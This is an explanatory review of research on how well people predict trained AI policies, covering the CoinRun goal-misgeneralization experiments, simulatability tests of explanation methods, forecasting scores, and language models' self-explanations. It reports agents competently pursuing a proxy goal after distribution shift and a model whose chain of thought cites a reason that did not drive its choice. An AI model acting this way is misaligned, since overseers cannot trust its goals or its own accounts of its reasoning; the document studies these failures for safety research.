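# Can people predict how a trained policy will behave in new situations?

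## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. A game-playing program maps the picture on the screen to a button press, and a driving system maps camera images to steering. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs score well, and usually nobody can understand the resulting rule just by reading it. People who build, use or supervise such a system therefore have to forecast its behaviour, and many of the important forecasts are about situations that were not in the training. Since the late 2010s, researchers in explainable AI, human-computer interaction, psychology and AI safety have measured how well people make these forecasts. Their results are hard to compare because the studies differ in what they asked people to predict, what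 was new about the test cases, and what score a person could have reached without knowing anything about the system.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the environment. A classifier or a language model that gives one answer to one input counts as a policy that acts only once.

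### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated a wide variety of levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The training distribution, which is the range of situations that training draws on and how often each occurs, therefore included many arrangements of obstacles but only one position for the coin.

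The researchers then put the coin at random places. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations where people trained or observed a system and those where they want to predict its behaviour. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This outcome is called goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

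The experiment is old and used small agents, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that a modest change in training removes the behaviour. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Since then, research has moved from demonstrating such failures to studying the conditions under which they arise.

### Five kinds of prediction

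A person who watches this agent may have to answer quite different questions about it:

- What will it do next: jump, move right, stand still?
- What goal is it pursuing: the coin, the wall, or just the right-hand side?
- Will it succeed, that is, get the coin in this level?
- It jumped here. Would it still jump if the enemy were gone?
- The developers have trained it further. Is the new version better than the old one?

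Researchers studying reinforcement-learning agents have mostly asked people to predict the agent's next action. These questions are easy to write and score, since the researcher only has to run the policy on some states and record what it does. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the answer may be easy to guess and that one action explains little about a run of hundreds or thousands. Questions about the agent's goal take more preparation, because they have a known right answer only if the researcher has trained several agents in the same environment on different rewards.

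To judge whether an update improved a policy, people need a standard for what counts as better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent in a grid of squares and then assessed its updated policies. The scoring rule, which they could see, gave 4 points for one kind of ball and 2 for another, and subtracted 2 for a third kind, 3 for entering lava, and 0.1 for every step. Thirty wasted steps therefore lose as many points as entering lava once, so a person who watches only for lava will misjudge some updates.

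Being good at one of these tasks doesn't necessarily make someone good at another. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One agent was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for dying quickly. A hundred people tried to identify each agent's goal from different explanations of its decisions. When the explanation stated the agent's next action in words, they picked the right goal 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so knowing the next action barely helped them identify the goal. When the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, they were right 53.0% of the time.

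Knowing an agent's goal may do little to help people predict how well it will perform. In a user study in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), people saw how a game frame would have to change for a Pac-Man agent to act differently. They identified what mattered to the agents' strategies better than people without this help, averaging 1.65 points out of 3 against 0.8. They were no better at choosing which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. The groups were small, with 23 and 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

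Something similar holds for simple formulas. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants on a formula that estimates apartment prices in New York. The formula used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature version were the best at predicting its output. But in the first experiment, seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the formula when it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. This difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment, when a note pointed out the odd layout. The researchers suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the layout.

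The kind of explanation people prefer can depend on their task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), some participants predicted a simulated AI's verdict on the fat content of a meal, and others judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. Participants who predicted the verdict preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while those who judged the meal preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet the second group caught more of the AI's errors when the explanations showed similar meals.

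All these studies tested people, and except for the unusual apartments, the test cases were close to the situations the systems had trained on or were designed for. The studies compared aids across tasks and found that an aid that improves one kind of prediction can leave another unchanged or make it worse. They don't establish that individuals who are good at one kind of prediction are bad at another.

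### New to the person, new to the policy

A situation can be new to the person predicting, to the policy, or to both. Suppose someone has watched the CoinRun agent play ten ordinary levels. An eleventh, with unfamiliar pits and the coin in its usual place, is new to the person but not to the policy, which trained on similar levels. If a tester has already seen the agent run past twenty misplaced coins and now predicts what it will do at the twenty-first, the situation is familiar to the tester, but new to the policy. Langosco and colleagues built levels that were new to both, with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

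People can be familiar with the subject matter of a situation that is new to the model, even if they have never seen the model handle it. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending and was trained only on older defendants, so younger defendants are new to it. Most people have known plenty of young adults, but they may never have seen this model make a prediction about one.

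Most studies test predictions only on situations that are new to the person, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a habit in machine learning. Researchers split one dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, so both parts follow the same distribution. The equivalent for an agent is to draw the test states from its own runs in the environment where it trained. This saves work and gives every question a clear answer. To test a real distribution shift, a researcher has to know what the training contained, build situations outside it, and find out what the policy does there. Even the first step is hard when the policy is a language model trained on a large part of the web.

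The choice of test cases affects results. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had the model's help did worse than the model alone on ordinary test cases in every task. On shifted cases the gap narrowed, and in predicting reoffending the assisted people occasionally did slightly better than the model. Good or bad performance on ordinary held-out cases is therefore weak evidence of how people will perform after a shift.

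*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a rare attempt to imitate the shifted case with an agent. Participants had to work out what triggered a change in a simulated car's behaviour. The car drove normally until it reached a particular position in traffic, then a second policy took over and, in one version, tried to hit other cars. Because the researchers built the switch by hand, the task measures whether people can work out when behaviour changes, not whether they can predict how a policy will behave in situations absent from its training.

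### Why training behaviour cannot settle the goal

Someone who has seen an agent play only ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, cannot tell whether it seeks the coin or just goes right, however closely they watch. Suppose they start by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed behaviour under the two hypotheses. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour on these levels, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even after any number of training episodes.

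Suppose that, once the coin is moved, a coin-seeking agent would ignore it with probability 0.05, through some mishap, and an agent that goes right would ignore it with probability 0.9. Seeing the agent ignore the coin once multiplies the odds of "goes right" by 0.9/0.05 = 18, which raises its probability from 50% to 18/19, or about 95%. Seeing this a second time raises it above 99%.

How well an observer can infer an agent's goal depends on which behavior they count as evidence. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, testing a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Suppose a true coin-seeker would succeed in 95% of levels. One collected coin then multiplies the odds that the agent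 seeks the coin by 0.95/0.555, about 1.7, which raises the probability from 50% to only 63%. The agent's movements were clearer evidence than its score. Armstrong and colleagues show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A person who took it for a coin-seeker and predicted success every time would have been right in most levels despite being wrong about the goal.

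Two hypotheses are also too few, because the coin always lay beside a wall in training, so "goes to the wall" fits the record equally well. The walk-through wall tested this third hypothesis, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases. Looking inside the system would have suggested the wrong prediction. The critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values at the wall, and its values barely changed with the coin.

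Sometimes the training does not determine which behaviour is correct in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, with a reward that did not favour colour over shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as going right. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount C. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so they allow it to end at any policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best. If returns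 run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, a policy that fails completely on those levels but is optimal elsewhere loses at most α. Training can therefore end with a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere if α is no larger than ε. If distinguishing levels make up a larger share β of the situations the policy meets in use, it can fall more than βC short of the best possible return.

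The theorem establishes that this can happen, but not how often. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A forecaster who knows something about training may also start from a prior that isn't even, for instance 80% for "goes right", because training tends to favour goals that are easier to learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that generalization follows regular patterns across more than 100 training pipelines, so such knowledge is useful. But observing the agent on ordinary levels will leave the 80% unchanged.

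A single informative answer from a person can identify which reward an agent should pursue. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that inferred two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, partly from unrewarded images of the shifted levels. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After that one bit of information and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

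### Chance, base rates and lazy strategies

The simplest score for a set of predictions is the percentage that are correct. It needs to be compared with the chance level and the base rate. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four goals to choose from and 50% on a yes-or-no question. The base rate is how often each answer is correct. If an agent moves right in 80 out of 100 frames, a person who always answers "right" scores 80%, far above chance, while knowing only that the agent usually moves right.

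Another simple strategy is to assume that the system answers correctly. The simulated AI of Buçinca and colleagues was right in 75% of cases, and the participants who predicted its verdicts could see each meal's true fat content. Anyone who always predicted the true answer would have scored 75% without reading any explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this in their simulation tests by balancing items the model got right against items it got wrong, so that the same strategy scores 50% on a two-way question.

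People can also assume that the system answers as they would themselves. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid people for accurate predictions of what GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, would choose in economic problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem the average prediction lay much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. This is anthropomorphic projection: predicting an AI's behaviour by assuming that it resembles a person's. Individuals' predictions also followed their own choices. The researchers describe both tendencies in one formula:

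prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

A person with no bias has ρ = 0 and r = 1. In an invented example, someone gives a stranger 10 dollars out of 100, the average person gives 30, and the AI gives 50. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, this person expects the AI to give 5 + 15 + 5 = 25 dollars, half the true figure. If the AI gave 20 dollars instead, the same ρ and r would produce a prediction of 5 + 15 − 2.50 = 17.50 dollars, close to the true figure. A high score on questions where the AI and people agree may therefore reflect only the AI's resemblance to people, so a fair test compares each prediction with the predictor's own answer.

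### Probabilities and confidence

The Brier score takes a forecaster's confidence into account, unlike a count of correct answers. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

Suppose the CoinRun agent ignores a misplaced coin in nine levels out of ten. A forecaster who gives this a probability of 90% each time scores 0.09, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone convinced that the agent seeks the coin, who says 5%, scores 0.81. Overstating the probability also hurts the score, since a forecast of 99% gets about 0.098, slightly worse than 90%. On average, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The base rate is still the natural comparison, because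 always saying 90% requires no knowledge of which level will be the exception.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove correct. For example, 60% of the answers a person gives with 60% confidence should be right (Winman, Juslin and colleagues, 2014, *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*). A participant can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the agent, by guessing at random among four goals and reporting 25% confidence each time.

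In the same psychological tradition, overconfidence is average confidence minus the proportion of predictions that are correct. If someone makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and six come true, their overconfidence is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* distinguishes three errors that the word can also refer to: overestimating one's own score, wrongly ranking oneself above others, and giving too narrow a range for an uncertain answer. A person can make one of these errors without the others.

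Many studies of AI systems record confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, which doesn't provide a Brier score or a calibration figure but can still show a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer altered versions of questions. When they could read an explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people who learned the agent's next action were less accurate the more confident they were.

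The choice of test items can make people look more overconfident than they are. Winman and colleagues review evidence that people look overconfident partly because researchers select tricky questions, which are exceptions to rules that usually hold. The effect often shrinks or disappears when questions are drawn at random from a natural environment. A test made up entirely of levels with misplaced coins contains only such exceptions. It fairly measures how wrong people are about shifted levels, but exaggerates the error of someone who will mostly encounter ordinary ones.

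## Predicting a model's output on a new input

The simplest way to test whether people can predict a system is to show them an input and ask what the system will output. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can answer correctly, but the word originally had a stricter meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, applied it to models that a person can take in as a whole, working through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. By this definition, a formula with two terms is simulatable, but a network with millions of parameters, a linear formula with thousands of terms and a very deep decision tree are not. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the word in Lipton's sense and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

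Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed measuring how well people predict a model's output, which makes it possible to test models that nobody could calculate by hand. In their forward simulation task, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their counterfactual simulation task, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. Because free-form answers are hard to collect in large numbers, Hase and Bansal edit the input themselves and ask people to predict the new output. Researchers call both versions "counterfactual simulation", although finding an edit that changes the output can be much harder than predicting the effect of one.

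### How the tests work

The forward test designed by Hase and Bansal has four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 inputs with their correct labels and the model's outputs.
2. The participant predicts the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The participant studies the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations of the outputs.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the new inputs again.

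The counterfactual test has only two rounds. In both, participants see an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predict the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original output.

The simulatability gain is the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them. Someone who gets 20 out of 32 right before seeing explanations and 23 afterwards goes from 62.5% to 71.9%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points.

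### What can go wrong

An explanation of a test input can reveal the model's output. For example, LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and its display includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explain only the learning examples in the forward test and only the original inputs in the counterfactual test. They list three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and prediction. One was a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues of a model that answers questions about pictures. Participants saw maps of the influential image regions during the test, but the maps still did not help them predict the model's answers.

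People also learn from examples without explanations, so a test of explanations needs a baseline in which people see the same examples without them. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier evaluation had one. Their own design has a smaller flaw. Participants study the examples a second time before the final round, so practice may account for some of any gain. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much.

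Hase and Bansal balance the items that the model gets right and wrong. In the counterfactual test, they also make half of the edits change the model's output, so always predicting "no change" scores only 50%. People must answer every item. An earlier test, by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2018, did not balance the items this way and let people skip some. It evaluated Anchor, a method that produces short rules for when a model will repeat an output. When people can skip items, a rule that covers very few inputs can look excellent, because they answer only when it applies.

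Newer studies don't always include these controls. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified 20 texts from each of two datasets, then predicted a model's output for each text while viewing an explanation of that output. The models were right on 80% to 90% of the items, so a participant who could classify the texts would have scored about that well without the explanations.

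### Small gains from five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which made 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right in about 81% of cases. The other predicted from a person's records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right in about 83%.

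Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed up to five features with their weights, and Anchor gave a rule. The prototype method used a network built to classify by similarity and showed the most similar known case. The decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits that ended in a different output. The composite combined all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Each response is counted twice, once under its task and once under its type of test.

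| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
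| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty intervals exclude zero, the ones for LIME on the income data and for the prototype method in the counterfactual test. If no explanation had any effect, about one comparison in twenty would pass this threshold by chance, so even these two results need repeating. The intervals are so wide that the study could easily have missed a gain of five points.

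An explanation can help or fail, depending on the item. In one item where explanations helped, the network classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version began "Mostly just bothers" and kept the words about a funny moment. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one, which correctly suggested that the output would stay the same. With LIME or prototype explanations, five out of six answers were right, up from three out of six.

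Another review praised "a bittersweet film", and the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two more words. This time the model's output switched to negative. The Anchor rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not cover the edited text. LIME's word weights were all tiny and did not suggest that the output would switch. After participants saw the explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers were right.

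The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had given its output. These ratings did not predict which students would answer the counterfactual items correctly. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of −2.9 to +5.2 points for reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 points for incomes. The composite explanations of the income model had one of the highest average ratings, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

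### Changing an output without being able to predict it

Some students told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people far more contact with the model. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people can do unaided with about 60% accuracy. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label, then edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence in that label, and they could see the confidence change as they typed. A test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember. Explanations appeared only during training, after the participant had guessed. Over 90 minutes, the average participant saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts.

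Participants still could not reliably predict the classifiers' outputs. Average accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 60.5% across the groups, against 50% for guessing, and no explanation made a statistically significant difference. One of the classifiers was a linear model that adds up a weight for each word. Participants who saw the weights scored 54.5%, and those who did not scored 53.1%. This model had far too many terms to be simulatable in Lipton's sense, although linear models are often considered easy to understand.

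Some explanations helped people edit reviews to change a classifier's verdict. For the other classifier, BERT, a neural network from 2018, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate its verdicts on about 13,700 further reviews. They then showed one group the 20 words that most strongly indicated each verdict in this imitation, along with highlights in the text. In the test phase, without the word lists, this group reversed the verdict on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations. Using a statistical model, they estimated the difference at 18.7 percentage points (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). LIME and another method that highlights words in a single review did not improve results in the test phase. People who saw the linear classifier's weights in training lowered its confidence by a further 2.9 points in the test, but the interval (−0.2 to 6.0)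 includes zero.

The participants who were best at changing BERT's verdicts were no better at predicting them than participants without explanations (55.7% correct against 57.1%). Arora and colleagues suggest that people can pick up a few associations without knowing how all the factors combine. This is plausible given how a linear model works. If "my" counts towards "fake", removing it makes that verdict less likely whatever the other words are, so a person can make a useful edit knowing only one weight, but needs the sum of all the weights to predict the verdict. Participants could also undo an edit if it moved the model's confidence the wrong way, whereas they had only one guess at the verdict.

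### House prices and unusual apartments

People predict a model's output well when they can keep its whole rule in mind. In the first apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,250 people saw ten apartments to get used to the task. Those given a model then guessed what price it would predict for each of twelve more. They were scored on the average difference between their guess and the model's price, and there was no chance level because the answer was a price. People predicted most accurately when they could see the coefficients of a two-feature model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

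The people who saw the eight-feature formula guessed its prices least accurately. That formula gave the same rounded prices as the shorter one for nearly all the apartments and had the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, but it also had six others. People who saw none of its coefficients guessed its prices better. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, but it appeared again when they repeated the study with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

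The last two apartments were unusual. For the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them. People who could not see the coefficients tended to underestimate the model's price, apparently because they assumed that the model would account for the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this mistake may have helped them correct the model's price, since people who can work out the inflated price may then keep their own estimates too close to it. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its price.

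### Human studies from 2026

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people can predict a system when its explanations are only partly right. Two hundred people looked at wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each in class A or class B. The AI classified each line by whether a short stretch, in a random place, contained an added peak or an added valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size surrounded that stretch. A coloured band marked the stretch but didn't reveal the class, so it could appear during the test. In three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the band so that it only partly covered the stretch.

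After 20 practice lines with feedback, each participant predicted 20 more of the same kind, where chance accuracy was 50%. Average accuracy was 69.0% when the band was in the right place, 62.5% when it covered 85% of the stretch, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%. The drop from full to 85% coverage could be noise, but the drops to 70% and 55% were clear. Among the 51 people with fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many others stayed near chance. Every group had some explanation, so the study does not measure whether having one improves predictions.

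The best form of explanation also depends on the model and the task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict the outputs of two small neural networks, one that sorted wines by quality and one that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Each network was explained using a simpler model that approximated it, shown as either a decision tree or a list of weights. For the mushroom network, people predicted with 78.7% accuracy when they could see the tree and 65.6% when they could see the weights, compared with 50% for guessing. For the wine network, when people had to work from memory, accuracy was higher with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). Every participant received explanations, so these figures compare the two formats but don't show whether either improved predictions over having no explanation.

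Participants then did the counterfactual task in its original form, changing one attribute to reverse the network's output. For wines, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials if they had learned from weights and in 26.8% if they had learned from a tree. The 50% benchmark doesn't apply because success depends on which attribute a person picks and how much they change it.

### Software in place of the human predictor

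Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model to make the predictions. In *ConSim* (2025), the language model receives a system's outputs with explanations and then predicts the system's outputs on new samples. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller language models would answer a second question about a Wikipedia passage. Pointing out the sentence that had most influenced the first answer raised the share of exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points. Pointing out the most influential word changed it by about one point at most.

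Much of this kind of gain may not be specific to the model being predicted. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the reasoning that Llama 3 had written for its first answer. This raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3's next answer, but also by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any of the three models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) likewise finds that language models can bypass the explanations when they make predictions.

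Software can also learn from an explanation much better than people do. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a trained program scored 94.5% on a counterfactual task after 16 examples with LIME, while people averaged 69.4% after 15. Both did best with LIME of the three explanation methods compared, so such programs may help researchers choose which explanations to test with people.

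*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies its use of trained stand-ins by citing an established correlation between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. The human studies give little support for this correlation. Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted accuracy, and Baer and colleagues found average correlations of 0.24 or less.

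### From simulation to forecasts after a shift

In most of the forward tests, the new inputs came from the same distribution as the examples. Even if someone scored 85% on such a test with all the controls in place, several other things would have to be true before we could expect them to predict the model's outputs after a distribution shift.

The person would need to have learned something about the model's rule, and a good score doesn't guarantee this. Of the 23 people who predicted the simulated AI well from fully correct explanations, only 12 could say that it looked for peaks and valleys. Nine described some other pattern, and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the shapes are hard to describe. But anyone relying on another pattern would make wrong predictions when that pattern and the rule gave different answers.

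What they learned would also have to stay true in the new situation. In a forward test on ordinary CoinRun levels, people who think the agent seeks the coin and people who think it just moves right would both get full marks. Explanations can also fail to hold for new inputs. LIME describes a model only near one input, and the Anchor rule for the film review stopped applying when one word was removed. The stand-in models in the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues agreed with the networks on 90% of the items, but their outputs often switched at different points. In a computer simulation of the participants, edits succeeded more often when they went well past the threshold in the explanation.

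The two-feature price formula is an exception. A person who knows it can calculate the model's price for any apartment, however unusual, because the formula describes the model completely. If a model is simulatable in Lipton's original sense, a person who can simulate it can also forecast its behaviour. The systems whose behaviour people most want to forecast are far too large to be simulatable in this sense.

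A correct understanding of a model helps people predict its output on an unusual input only if they apply it. The participants who expected the price model to make allowance for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms had just watched it price ordinary apartments. They seem to have assumed it would do what a sensible person would, but a model is likely to differ from a sensible person on unusual cases.

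Predicting a model's output is also easier than predicting the consequences of using it. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them survived. Anyone who knew this could predict the model's score for the next asthma patient. If a hospital then used the scores to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less of it, and the scores would no longer match their risk of dying.

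Counterfactual tests are arguably closer to predicting behavior in new situations, because they use inputs that someone has deliberately changed. Many of the edited film reviews were unlike anything a critic would write, such as "vibrant with devoid events", so the network was processing text outside its training distribution. The prototype method's 9.5-point gain came from this kind of test, although that figure also includes the income data. The original version of the task is even harder, because the person has to find a change that matters without being given one.

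But these edits were small and mostly random. Hase and Bansal changed one to three entries in a person's records or, where possible, at most five words in a review, and participants could always see the original input and the model's output for it. A counterfactual question tests whether people can predict behavior under a shift only if the edit separates features that occurred together in training. Asking whether the CoinRun agent would still run to the end if the coin were moved to the middle tests knowledge of its goal, whereas asking whether it would still jump if the enemy were gone only tests knowledge of how it handles enemies. To write questions of the first kind, a researcher has to know which features coincided in the training data, and none of these studies chose its edits that way.

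## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. It may be a chain of thought, which the model writes before answering, or a post-hoc explanation, which it writes afterwards to justify the answer.

Neither kind of explanation necessarily describes the computation that produced the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show's position in the list mattered more. The model picked it 30 times out of 30 when it came first and 4 times out of 30 when it came last.

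An explanation can help someone predict a model's answers even if it leaves out their real cause. It may state a rule that fits the model's answers to similar questions, much as LIME's weighted sum fits a classifier near one input. It may also reveal what the model treats as true, or contain facts about the subject that would help someone predict any competent model's answers. In the television example, the explanation "it picks famous shows" gives correct predictions as long as the famous show is at the top of the list, but fails when someone moves that show lower.

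*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a counterfactual test. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and a language model writes follow-up questions. A person or another language model then reads the explanation and predicts how the first model will answer the follow-up questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes one of the 2023 paper's examples. In it, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader also has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Chen and colleagues measured prediction accuracy only when the predictor had seen the explanation. Later studies also measured it without the explanation,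 as a baseline.

### People gain little

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* asked 28 students, most of whom used language models often, to predict GPT-4's answers. The students saw its answers to 50 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, in the style of "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and predicted its answers to seven altered versions of each. Language models freely wrote three of the versions as follow-up questions, and the other four came from specific kinds of edit. Students made each prediction once without GPT-4's explanation and once with it. They had to choose yes or no, so guessing would score 50%.

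The last column of the table gives the score for always predicting that the answer stays the same. This score comes from the full dataset, so it only roughly approximates the score on the 50 questions that people saw.

| Altered question | Without explanation | With explanation | Always "same answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Follow-up by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
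| Follow-up by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| Condition changed | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| Fact added | 76% | 82% | 65% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Quantity word changed, e.g. "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | 60% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | 54% |

The overall gain of two points could be noise, and some of it may come from seeing the questions twice. The type of question mattered far more than the explanation. When the edit changed a condition, people did worse than guessing, which suggests they had a wrong idea of how GPT-4 would respond and weren't merely unsure.

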